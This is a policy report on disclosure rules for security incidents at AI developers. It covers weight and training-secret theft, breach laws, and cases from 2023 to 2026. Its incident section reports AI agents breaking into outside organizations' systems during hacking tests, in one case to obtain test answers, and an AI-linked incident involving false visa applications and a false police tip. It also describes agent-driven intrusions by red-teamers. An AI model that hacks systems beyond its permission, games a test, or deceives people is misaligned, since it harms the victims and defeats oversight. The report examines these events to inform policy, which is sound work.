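# Which security incidents at AI developers should trigger mandatory disclosure?

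## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what a disclosure rule consists of

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models. A frontier developer trains the most capable ones, and California's law on frontier developers sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations. AI developers hold material that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. A disclosure rule requires a company to report a security incident to the public, its investors, the people affected, or, in confidence, a government body.

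In a rule it proposed in April 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counted more than three dozen federal disclosure rules in force, covering nuclear reactors, banks, ships and defense contractors, among others. Every state also has a data breach law. Legislators and agencies wrote most of these rules with other industries in mind, so whether an AI developer must report a theft depends heavily on what the thief took.

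### What a developer holds

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored in a discrete file, so a developer can keep them on a small number of guarded servers, but anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, points out that a thief with the weights needs no research of their own. The thief can use the model at once or fine-tune it (train it a little further for a new purpose). Company policy has concentrated on protecting weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found weight-security measures in 11 of the 12 frontier safety policies then published.

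Design secrets are the unpublished know-how for building a model: its architecture, training recipe, data mixture, experiment results and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a slightly different term, "algorithmic insights", which excludes raw datasets but includes methods from every stage of development. Some of these methods improve the original training run. Others improve the model afterward, often cheaply, or help the finished model answer faster and better.

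The value of such know-how is easiest to see in computing power. From 2012 to 2023, according to the figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. On that trend a rival who is one year behind on methods needs nearly three times the computing power to get the same result. (The trend includes methods that researchers published openly, so one company's secrets are worth only some part of it.)

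A stolen method also remains useful for later models. The RAND study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole it before its inventors published it would have gained a way to improve every language model they trained afterwards, though not a working model. The study therefore rates some design secrets as more strategically valuable than any single model.

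A training recipe is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief might sell it to someone who has them. The advantage a method gives may last for years, or only a few weeks if other developers find it independently. Stealing weights can also expose methods, since a copy of the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

The owner cannot undo the loss. A bank can reissue a card and an administrator can change a password, but a developer has no substitute for a training method that works, and a court that orders a former employee to return files cannot make that person forget what they contained. Stolen weights are just as hard to get back. However, a stolen model stays the same unless the thief can improve it, and the developer's next model will usually surpass it.

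Much of the later argument over broad and narrow duties depends on whether the public should care about these thefts. The case for a mandatory report is weak if a stolen method only reduces its owner's market share, but much stronger if it helps a hostile government catch up or lets a small group bring a freely available model up to a dangerous level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether the spread of general-purpose methods is good or bad for society, and call the question highly contested.

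A developer also holds personal data, including users' account details, payment information and long, sometimes intimate conversations, and employees' payroll and identity records. A thief can use these for fraud or blackmail. The victims are outside the company's management, and they can often limit the harm if they learn of the theft in time.

Finally, developers hold material that belongs to customers and governments, such as documents a business uploads for analysis or technical information that comes with a defense contract. The owner may have more at stake than the developer, so contracts and procurement rules often require notice. CISA lists the Defense Department's rule for its contractors among existing federal reporting duties.

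### How it gets out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogued 44 ways to get at design secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from Irregular, the security company that worked with RAND on an earlier study, gives the number for weights as 38. The six additional methods mostly involve watching people or talking to them, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher out in conversation. These methods can work for design secrets because a good idea about training may fit in a few sentences, while a weight file is far too big to take out of a building that way.

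The familiar route is outside intrusion, in which an attacker steals a password, exploits outdated software, or tricks an employee into granting access. The attacker can steal design secrets without reaching the servers that hold the weights, because staff discuss those secrets in documents and chat channels, as the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system showed.

An insider has permission to read the material and does wrong by passing it on. A disclosure rule triggered by "unauthorized access" may therefore miss a researcher who copies files that the job entitled them to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their definitions on whether the transfer was authorized, regardless of what the person's login allowed.

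Attackers can also reach a developer through its suppliers. They may steal the developer's information from a vendor's systems, or plant malicious code in an open-source component that AI companies build into their software. The supplier may discover the incident before the developer does, or may not tell the developer about it.

Accidental release can happen without an attacker, such as when someone sets the wrong permissions on a storage folder or says too much in a conference talk. A newer example is an AI coding assistant with access to a whole codebase, which can show one team's restricted work to people who have no right to see it.

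Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, differs from the other kinds of theft because nobody breaks in and no internal file leaves the company. A rival signs up for the public service, sends a very large number of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gets a share of the original model's abilities, but not the weights or the recipe. OpenAI alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly in this way. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, an article for lawyers, compares a reported $6 million or so of training computation for R1 with more than $2 billion to develop ChatGPT-5. That comparison probably overstates the saving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million for a related model, V3, left out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put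 the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

The RAND team asked 20 experts about these routes, and they were most worried about human sources, such as bribed or planted employees and staff who talk too freely. Exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised software components were among the routes they judged feasible for even the weakest class of attacker, which the study describes as one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. Nobody has a count of actual thefts to check these judgments against, and one would be hard to make without reports from the companies.

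### Why trade-secret law does not fill the gap

Trade-secret law is the most natural fit for design secrets. Under the federal definition, which the Mondaq article sets out, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Unpublished training methods can meet that test. *Common questions on AI and trade secrecy* (2025), a post on the law blog Written Description, says that weights can "potentially" meet it too. Distillation is less settled, since lawyers still dispute whether a model's answers can reveal a trade secret at all.

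The owner of a stolen trade secret can sue the thief in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. These remedies do not require the owner to disclose the theft, and the company decides whether to sue, call the FBI or say nothing.

A developer may well prefer to say nothing about a theft. A lawsuit makes the theft public, and the defendant will argue that the developer's security was too weak to count as reasonable. The developer also risks losing trade secret protection, which Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) warned may be "forever lost" for model parameters if outsiders find a way to reverse engineer them.

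### The parts of a disclosure rule

Every disclosure rule specifies whom it covers, what triggers it, how soon notice is due, and who receives it. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as summarized in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers frontier developers and is triggered by a "critical safety incident". That term covers four kinds of incident, including unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration (copying out without permission), that results in death or bodily injury. The developer must report the incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

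All four parts of a rule must apply before it requires disclosure. A company covered by SB 53 can have its weights stolen and still owe no report under that branch if nobody has been hurt.

Other rules combine the parts differently. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security reviewed 52 federal cyber reporting requirements, some in force and some proposed. The law firm Wiley Rein summarized the findings in *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Deadlines ranged from one hour to 60 days. Triggers used phrases such as "substantial loss" and "serious impact", which agencies interpret in different ways. The department proposed a model rule with a 72-hour deadline and a trigger that mentions networks, business operations, personal information and critical infrastructure. The trigger does not name stolen know-how, though a "substantial loss of confidentiality"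 on a network might include it.

### What the rules are for

Differences in purpose explain much of this variety. CISA sorts the existing rules into two groups, one concerned with national security, the economy and public safety, the other with privacy, consumers and investors. Separating investors from consumers is more useful here, and gives three purposes.

Some disclosure rules require notice to the people whose data leaked, so that they can protect themselves by, for example, freezing an account or changing a password. Others require public notice, so that investors can tell whether an incident changes what a company is worth.

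The remaining rules let the government respond to incidents, and the notice usually goes to an agency in confidence. These rules tend to have the shortest deadlines, since an agency can do little about an attack that ended two months ago. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA)*, the agency's page on the law behind its proposed rule, lists the intended uses of the reports: sending help to victims, spotting trends across industries, and warning other likely targets.

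Does that last purpose require compulsion? *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, gives arguments for and against government involvement in AI security generally. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard their intellectual property, and many have the money and skill to do it. But they are racing each other, security slows them down, and market incentives may not lead them to protect themselves well enough against the most capable foreign governments.

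Developers appear to have even less incentive to disclose incidents than to improve their security. They keep most of the benefit of better security, but when they report a theft, they bear the embarrassment while much of the benefit goes to competitors who learn what to look for. All three compliance schemes that Mitch and colleagues sketch include incident reporting, including the one that industry would run itself.

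The first breach-notification law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), was a response to identity theft, and its trigger closely followed that purpose. The bill's findings cite 1,932 cases in Los Angeles County in 2000, more than double the year before, and state that victims "must act quickly to minimize the damage". As first enacted, the trigger covered only the details an identity thief needs: a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identification number, or a financial account number with its access code. It excluded encrypted data, presumably because a thief could not read it. The law required notice to the California residents concerned.

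Suppose an intruder steals two files from an AI developer, one with customers' names and unencrypted Social Security numbers, the other with the complete training recipe for the developer's next model. Under the 2002 law, the company would have to notify every Californian in the first file. It would not have to tell anyone about the second, because customers could do nothing to protect themselves from its loss. A rule for investors would need a trigger based on how much the recipe matters to the company's value. For a rule meant to help government respond, the recipe's value would matter less than who took it, what they could build with it, and whether the same intruder was already inside other developers' systems.

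## Incidents from 2023 to 2026 that a rule has to sort

A theft much like that of the second file happened at OpenAI in early 2023, but the public did not learn of it until July 2024. It is one of nine incidents, most of them from 2026, that a disclosure rule for AI developers would have to deal with. In five of them, someone obtained a developer's information or tried to, which makes the developer a victim. In the other four, a developer's own models did something to an outsider. When a model breaks into another organization's systems, its developer has caused the harm and may be the only party that knows about it.

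### Taken from developers

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and so did not obtain the model weights. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

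According to the newspaper's sources, the executives had two reasons for this. The hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The executives also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security.

The first reason matches the logic of breach-notification law. No law then in force appears to have required a report, since no state had yet passed a frontier AI law and OpenAI had no public shareholders. The second reason is weaker because it depended entirely on the company's own opinion of who the hacker was. The FBI might have known more, or might have agreed, but OpenAI did not ask. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI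 fired him in 2024 and said these concerns were not the reason.

Google went to the FBI about a theft by one of its employees. Prosecutors said at trial that Linwei Ding, a software engineer, moved more than 14,000 files from Google's network to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. Ding evaded Google's internal monitoring by first pasting text and diagrams into a note-taking app on a work laptop. Meanwhile, Ding became chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another.

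The stolen files described the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. They were more about building the machines that train models than about designing the models. A rule that defined design secrets only as architectures and training recipes might not cover the best-documented theft from an AI developer so far.

According to the indictment, Google noticed Ding uploading files in early December 2023, and an investigator questioned Ding on December 8. Ding signed a statement that all copies were gone and did not mention the earlier uploads. On December 29, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company. It then searched Ding's network history and found a year of copying. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024.

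A rule that counts days from discovery could date Google's discovery of the theft to December 8 or December 29. If it used December 8, a 15-day deadline would have expired before the company understood that it had anything serious to report. Using December 29 would mean that a company could put off its deadline by investigating slowly. Any such rule has to choose between these starting points or require a short early notice and a fuller one later.

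Google chose to tell the FBI, since trade-secret law leaves that decision to the owner. Its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so it may also have had to consider whether investors would think the theft important. That test would have been hard to meet at a company of Alphabet's size. The public learned of the case on March 6, 2024, when the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a grand jury had indicted Ding the day before and that agents had arrested him that morning. The original charges, which the department set out in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, were four counts of stealing trade secrets.

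Prosecutors later added a charge of economic espionage, which requires proof of intent to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of both theft and espionage. On August 20 the judge acquitted him of espionage but let the theft conviction stand, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that this was not enough to prove deliberate collusion with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

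The State Department was less hesitant, and on October 19 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities, including Ding's own company and a startup investor and its funds, under a 2023 law against significant theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports the prosecution's evidence that Ding had taken over 2,000 pages containing trade secrets and had told investors that copying and modifying Google's technology would be enough to build an AI supercomputer.

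Two of the 2026 incidents started as invited tests. Many technology companies run bug bounty programs, which reward outside researchers for finding and reporting security flaws. On July 25, researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) includes the firm's own summary, and Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) describes the effort as part of a bug-hunting program. The public heard about it in September. OpenAI employees may well discuss unpublished work with ChatGPT, so the same access could have been very useful to a thief.

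The second test, by the security startup Cathedral, caused more argument. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency founded the company in 2026. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents found ways into Anthropic's business systems through outside software for sales, personnel and administration. Cathedral's draft report lists what the agents reached, including salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in October, and the story became public on October 26.

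According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on the Washington Post's reporting, Anthropic confirms that Cathedral got into a limited set of systems. Anthropic says these held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. It also says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Anthropic told federal officials, apparently by choice, though the date is unknown. Whether a breach-notification law required Anthropic to notify anyone depends on exactly which details the records contained.

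Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke the rules of the bounty program, and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to the minimum, in line with good research practice. Both have something to gain from their version, because Cathedral sells security tools and is seeking government contracts, while Anthropic would like to reassure its customers. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but that most companies struggle with this.

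A trigger based on "unauthorized access" fits this case awkwardly. If Anthropic's invitation to testers covers the entry, the access was authorized and the company doesn't have to report it, even though strangers read its internal messages. If breaking the program's rules makes the entry unauthorized, any tester who breaks them could create a legal duty to report, and companies might become more reluctant to invite testers.

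Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights. Its list leaves out the Slack messages about advanced models, which are much the same kind of material that OpenAI lost in 2023.

In the fifth incident, on September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). Prosecutors allege that an engineer at the company, a Saudi national, had hidden it there about two days earlier. OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI sometime in the next nine days. Agents arrested the engineer on October 9, and the case became public on October 13.

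The engineer pleaded not guilty on November 6 to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). He was out on bond by late November, Combs reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

OpenAI had good reason to notify the FBI confidentially and not announce the discovery at once, since a public notice on September 30 would have warned the suspect. After finding the recorder, the company put a camera in the room and filmed the engineer coming in and checking behind the television. Staff also found a second recorder in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identification. The case is a practical argument for separating government reports from public ones and letting investigators delay the public ones.

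It is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI lost. The recorder's contents were encrypted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied "model weights, source code, or customer data". Like Anthropic's statement, this list omits design secrets that people say aloud or write in messages, although an executive conference room is an obvious place to hear them. A rule that requires confirmed exfiltration would not cover this case until someone decrypted the recordings. It would also fall outside the theft provision in California's frontier AI law, which is limited to weights.

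In three of the five incidents, including the recorder case, a foreign government's role is uncertain. Prosecutors in the recorder case said that the Saudi government first paid for one-way tickets home for the engineer's wife and child, and that a member of the Saudi military booked them on another flight after a cancellation. The defense replied that this person was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem. In 2023 OpenAI decided for itself that no government was involved. In Ding's case, a jury decided the question after more than two years, and the judge then disagreed with the jury. In the first days after a theft, a developer will rarely know who was behind it, so if a rule applied only to theft on behalf of a foreign state, developers could nearly always say they had no proof.

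None of these five incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. In the clearest public cases of leaked weights, the leaker already had a copy. In March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a version of an older model from Mistral, a French developer, appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it.

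No theft from a frontier developer's own servers appears to have been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened. A skilled thief may leave no trace, and a developer that discovered a theft might have no duty to disclose it. The 2023 intrusion shows that a company can keep a serious loss secret for over a year.

### Done by developers' models

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the break-in was carried out by agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call this the first known autonomous cyber incident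 carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

From Hugging Face's side, this was an ordinary break-in at an AI company, and Hugging Face was the first to tell the public. It is less clear when OpenAI knew. The unanswered questions Arnold and Llerena listed in July included how OpenAI had detected the breach and how quickly it had alerted those affected. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI later published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. OpenAI also reported the incident to the European Union's AI Office, though it is doubtful that any law in California or the EU required it to report.

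OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. According to McKerchar (2026), of the security company Sophos, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet and found three in which Claude had broken into an outside organization's real systems. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic published the findings on July 30. Two of the three organizations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to Aviatrix, another security company.

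The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concludes from the episode that when a model breaks into someone else's systems, the developer may hold the only good record of what happened and may never look at it unless something outside the company prompts it to. In this case the prompt was a public disclosure by a competitor, OpenAI. The episode is some of the best evidence available that one company's report can help others find problems they had missed. However, OpenAI's report was voluntary, and a confidential report would have helped them only if the agency had passed the warning on.

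Irregular, the security company that had worked with RAND on weight theft, ran the tests behind Anthropic's incidents and also tested other developers' models. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests in May. Irregular told the developers in late July and later confirmed that the breaches all came from the same issue.

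The four developers disclosed their parts of the incident separately, over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems. Fischer and Presta write that Google confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

Constantin argues that the separate announcements misled people. They made it look as if four developers had each lost control of a model, which sounds like a warning about what the models can do. The cause was one faulty test setup at a shared supplier, which is mainly a problem of managing suppliers. If all four developers had reported to the same agency in the same week, the agency could have spotted the connection almost immediately. Instead, journalists identified the shared supplier in August, and Irregular did not confirm the full list until September. A rule that binds only frontier developers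 would not have required Irregular to report, although it had information about all four.

OpenAI was slower when the victim was a government. One of its agents breached the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

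Companies have a fair argument for investigating before they disclose, since early reports are often wrong. But the Australian officials needed very little information to begin their own checks, mainly that an outside agent had been in the system and roughly when. Notifying the right office would have mattered as much as notifying it sooner, so a rule needs to name a recipient as well as a deadline.

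In October 2026 Anthropic reported an incident that involved false visa applications and a false tip to the police. The harm came from deception, so a disclosure trigger limited to break-ins would not cover it.

Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report incidents in which its models break out and attack others, and that no such incident has clearly met the definition in the state laws. Still, the case for notifying victims is simpler here than for almost any theft of design secrets, because an organization that learns of an intrusion can fix the vulnerability and check what the intruder touched. The theft of a training method usually has no outside victim who could act on the news.

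### From discovery to first notice

In the two cases where a developer suspected an employee, it went to the FBI within days of understanding what had happened. It had an obvious reason to report, since only the government could search a home or make an arrest. OpenAI saw no such benefit in 2023 and told no one outside the company. A mandatory rule would probably make the most difference in cases like this, where the developer has little to gain from reporting.

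The evidence for this is thin because there are few cases, several important dates are missing, and the cases include only incidents that eventually became public. Developers may have kept others quiet for longer, or permanently. The table counts from when the developer learned of the incident, which can be long after it happened. For example, Google found Ding's first uploads about 19 months after he made them.

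| Incident | When the developer knew | First known notice outside the company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's discussion forum | By April 2023; exact date unknown | None from OpenAI; press report in July 2024 | More than 14 months |
| Ding's copying of Google files | In part by December 8, 2023; in full after December 29 | FBI, by January 6, 2024 | At most 29 days from the first date, or 8 from the second |
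| Hacktron's entry into OpenAI accounts | Unknown; the entry was on July 25, 2026 | Public, September 2026 | Unknown |
| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems | By October 2026; exact date unknown | Federal officials, date unknown; public on October 26 | Unknown |
| Recorder in OpenAI's conference room | September 30, 2026 | FBI, by October 9, 2026 | At most 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Unknown as of July 2026 | Public, July 21, 2026; date of any earlier notice to Hugging Face unknown | Unknown |
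| Irregular's tests: Anthropic | Between July 21 and 30, 2026 | Public, July 30, 2026; date of notice to the victims unknown | At most 9 days |
| Irregular's tests: OpenAI and Meta | Late July 2026 | Public, by August 2026; exact dates unknown | Unknown |
| Irregular's tests: Google | Late July 2026 | Public, mid-September 2026 | About 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | Unknown | Australian government, date unknown | About a month |
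| False visa applications and police tip (Anthropic) | Unknown | Public, October 2026 | Unknown |

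## First check: was personal data exposed?

State breach-notification laws require notice when a company exposes specified kinds of personal information. They are the first rules to check after a theft because they apply to companies of almost every size and industry. AI developers must follow them too, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). There is no general federal equivalent, though federal statutes cover some industries, such as health care and finance. Which state's law applies depends on where the affected people live, so one intrusion at a developer with users nationwide can trigger dozens of these laws.

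### How California's law works

California's law, section 1798.82 of its Civil Code, is a good model for the rest. The current text, which appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025), has a longer list of data than the 2002 version. It covers a person's name together with at least one of the following:

- a Social Security number, or a driver's license, passport, tax or similar government number
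- a bank account or card number, with any code needed to use it
- medical or health insurance information
- genetic data, or biometric data used to confirm identity
- data from automated license plate readers

A username or email address also counts, even without a name, but only if it was exposed with a password or security answer that opens an online account.

The trigger is "unauthorized acquisition" of computerized data containing this information. A reasonable belief that an unauthorized person acquired the data is enough. This wording handles insiders better than a test of unauthorized access. The law exempts employees who acquire data in good faith for the company's purposes, but not someone who copies payroll files to sell them, even if their login opened the folder.

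Encrypted data is exempt unless the thief probably also got the key and the company reasonably believes the key would make the data readable.

The company must notify the affected Californians within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach. This deadline took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025). The old standard was "the most expedient time possible". A company may take longer if law enforcement asks it to wait, or if it needs time to work out the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The exception for scoping and restoration could weaken the deadline considerably, since working out the scope is often the slow part.

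If more than 500 Californians get the notice, the company must also send a sample copy to the state attorney general within 15 days of notifying those residents. The attorney general may not hear of a breach until 45 days after the company discovered it, which is too late to help stop an attack.

A company that holds personal information belonging to someone else must tell the owner immediately if that information is exposed, and the owner then tells the affected individuals. This matters for AI developers because business customers upload personnel files and client records to the developers' services.

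### When harm is unlikely

California requires notice even if the breach is unlikely to hurt anyone, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *California*. Some other states excuse a company that concludes harm is unlikely. At the end of 2009, 45 states had breach laws. At least 25 of them required notice once an unauthorized person had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if there was reason to expect harm to consumers (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*).

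The argument for the excuse is that people who receive too many pointless letters will start to ignore them. But the company judges its own breach, and it saves money and embarrassment by finding the breach harmless. OpenAI made a similar judgment in 2023, when its executives decided that the hacker was no threat to national security.

States also differ on deadlines and on who hears about a breach. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, found that only 20 set a deadline in days, ranging from 30 to 60. Thirty-six require notice to the attorney general or another state agency, but only 21 have a website where the public can search the reports.

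In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the level of risk to decide who must be told. It covers far more data than California's list, since personal data means any information about an identifiable person. It also covers more kinds of event, including accidental loss and access without copying. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, describe three levels:

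- If the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk, the company tells nobody but must keep a record of it.
- Otherwise, Article 33 requires a report to the national data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of the company becoming aware of the breach.
- If the breach is likely to cause a high risk, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected as well, without undue delay.

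The authority can overrule a company's decision not to tell people. A company can send a brief report within the 72 hours and fill in the details later, which would suit a case like Google's, where the full extent of the copying became clear only after weeks.

These rules may soon loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that companies should have to report a breach to the authority only when it is likely to cause a high risk, and should have 96 hours to do so (LexBlog, 2025). The EU's data protection authorities support both changes, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The 72-hour rule applies in the meantime.

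### Why a stolen recipe usually falls outside

Even California's longer list doesn't cover a training recipe, which contains no Social Security numbers or medical histories. The GDPR gives nearly the same result. A stolen code repository usually includes its engineers' names and work email addresses, which are personal data, but losing them would probably pose so little risk that the developer would only have to record the breach.

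The theft of a recipe can still trigger these laws if personal data is stolen with it. For example, an intruder who copies a shared drive may take a payroll file along with the recipe, and the company must then write to its employees. Under California's law, the letter has to list the types of personal information involved, such as Social Security numbers, and describe the incident in general terms, but it doesn't have to mention the recipe. The government might still not learn that a rival now knows how to build the company's next model.

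Training data can have the same effect, because developers train some models on users' conversations, in which people may discuss their illnesses. California's list includes a person's medical history or condition, but only in combination with their name, so a developer that strips names from its logs may fall outside that law. The GDPR would still apply if someone could identify the users from what they wrote. Since health data makes a high risk more likely, the developer might have to tell those users as well as the authority.

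### Whether weights contain personal data

If a thief takes only the weights, it is harder to tell whether personal data was exposed, because a model can memorize parts of the text it was trained on. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Someone who steals a model's weights can try the same thing without the filters and usage limits of a public service.

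European regulators disagree about whether this makes the weights personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, because it holds only learned relationships between fragments of text. If so, stealing the weights cannot be a personal data breach in itself.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a different view: a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities should decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, either directly or through queries, must be insignificant.

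California amended its consumer privacy act in 2024 to specify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. But the state's breach law is a separate statute with a narrower definition of personal information. Model weights that could reproduce someone's name and Social Security number might meet that definition, although this reading seems untested. A name and phone number would not be enough, because the definition does not list phone numbers.

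Under the Board's approach, a developer whose weights were stolen would have to judge within 72 hours how much personal data a thief could extract and how much harm it could do. The developer might also be reluctant to report the theft as a personal data breach if it had already told regulators that its model was anonymous, because the report would contradict that claim. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so the pending EU changes may not settle the question.

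### Do these laws work?

Romanosky and colleagues were the first to measure whether breach laws reduce identity theft. They used identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in those that did not yet have one. After controlling for lasting differences between states, national trends, and factors such as income and unemployment, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

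That estimate is uncertain. In a working version of the study, Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. ClearanceJobs' *Are State Laws Working Against ID Thefts* (2008) reported that an even earlier version, with fewer years of data, had found no evidence of any reduction. Many victims also never complain to the FTC, and the complaints include thefts unrelated to companies, such as stolen wallets. The researchers also found that stricter laws did no better than weaker ones, so a broader disclosure duty may not be more effective.

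*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses FTC data up to 2020 to estimate the effects of individual provisions of these laws. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states that had not, with the weights chosen to match the adopting state's earlier identity theft rates. The estimated effect is the difference between their identity theft rates after adoption.

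| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify individuals | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Notice for encrypted data if the key was taken too | −11.5% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

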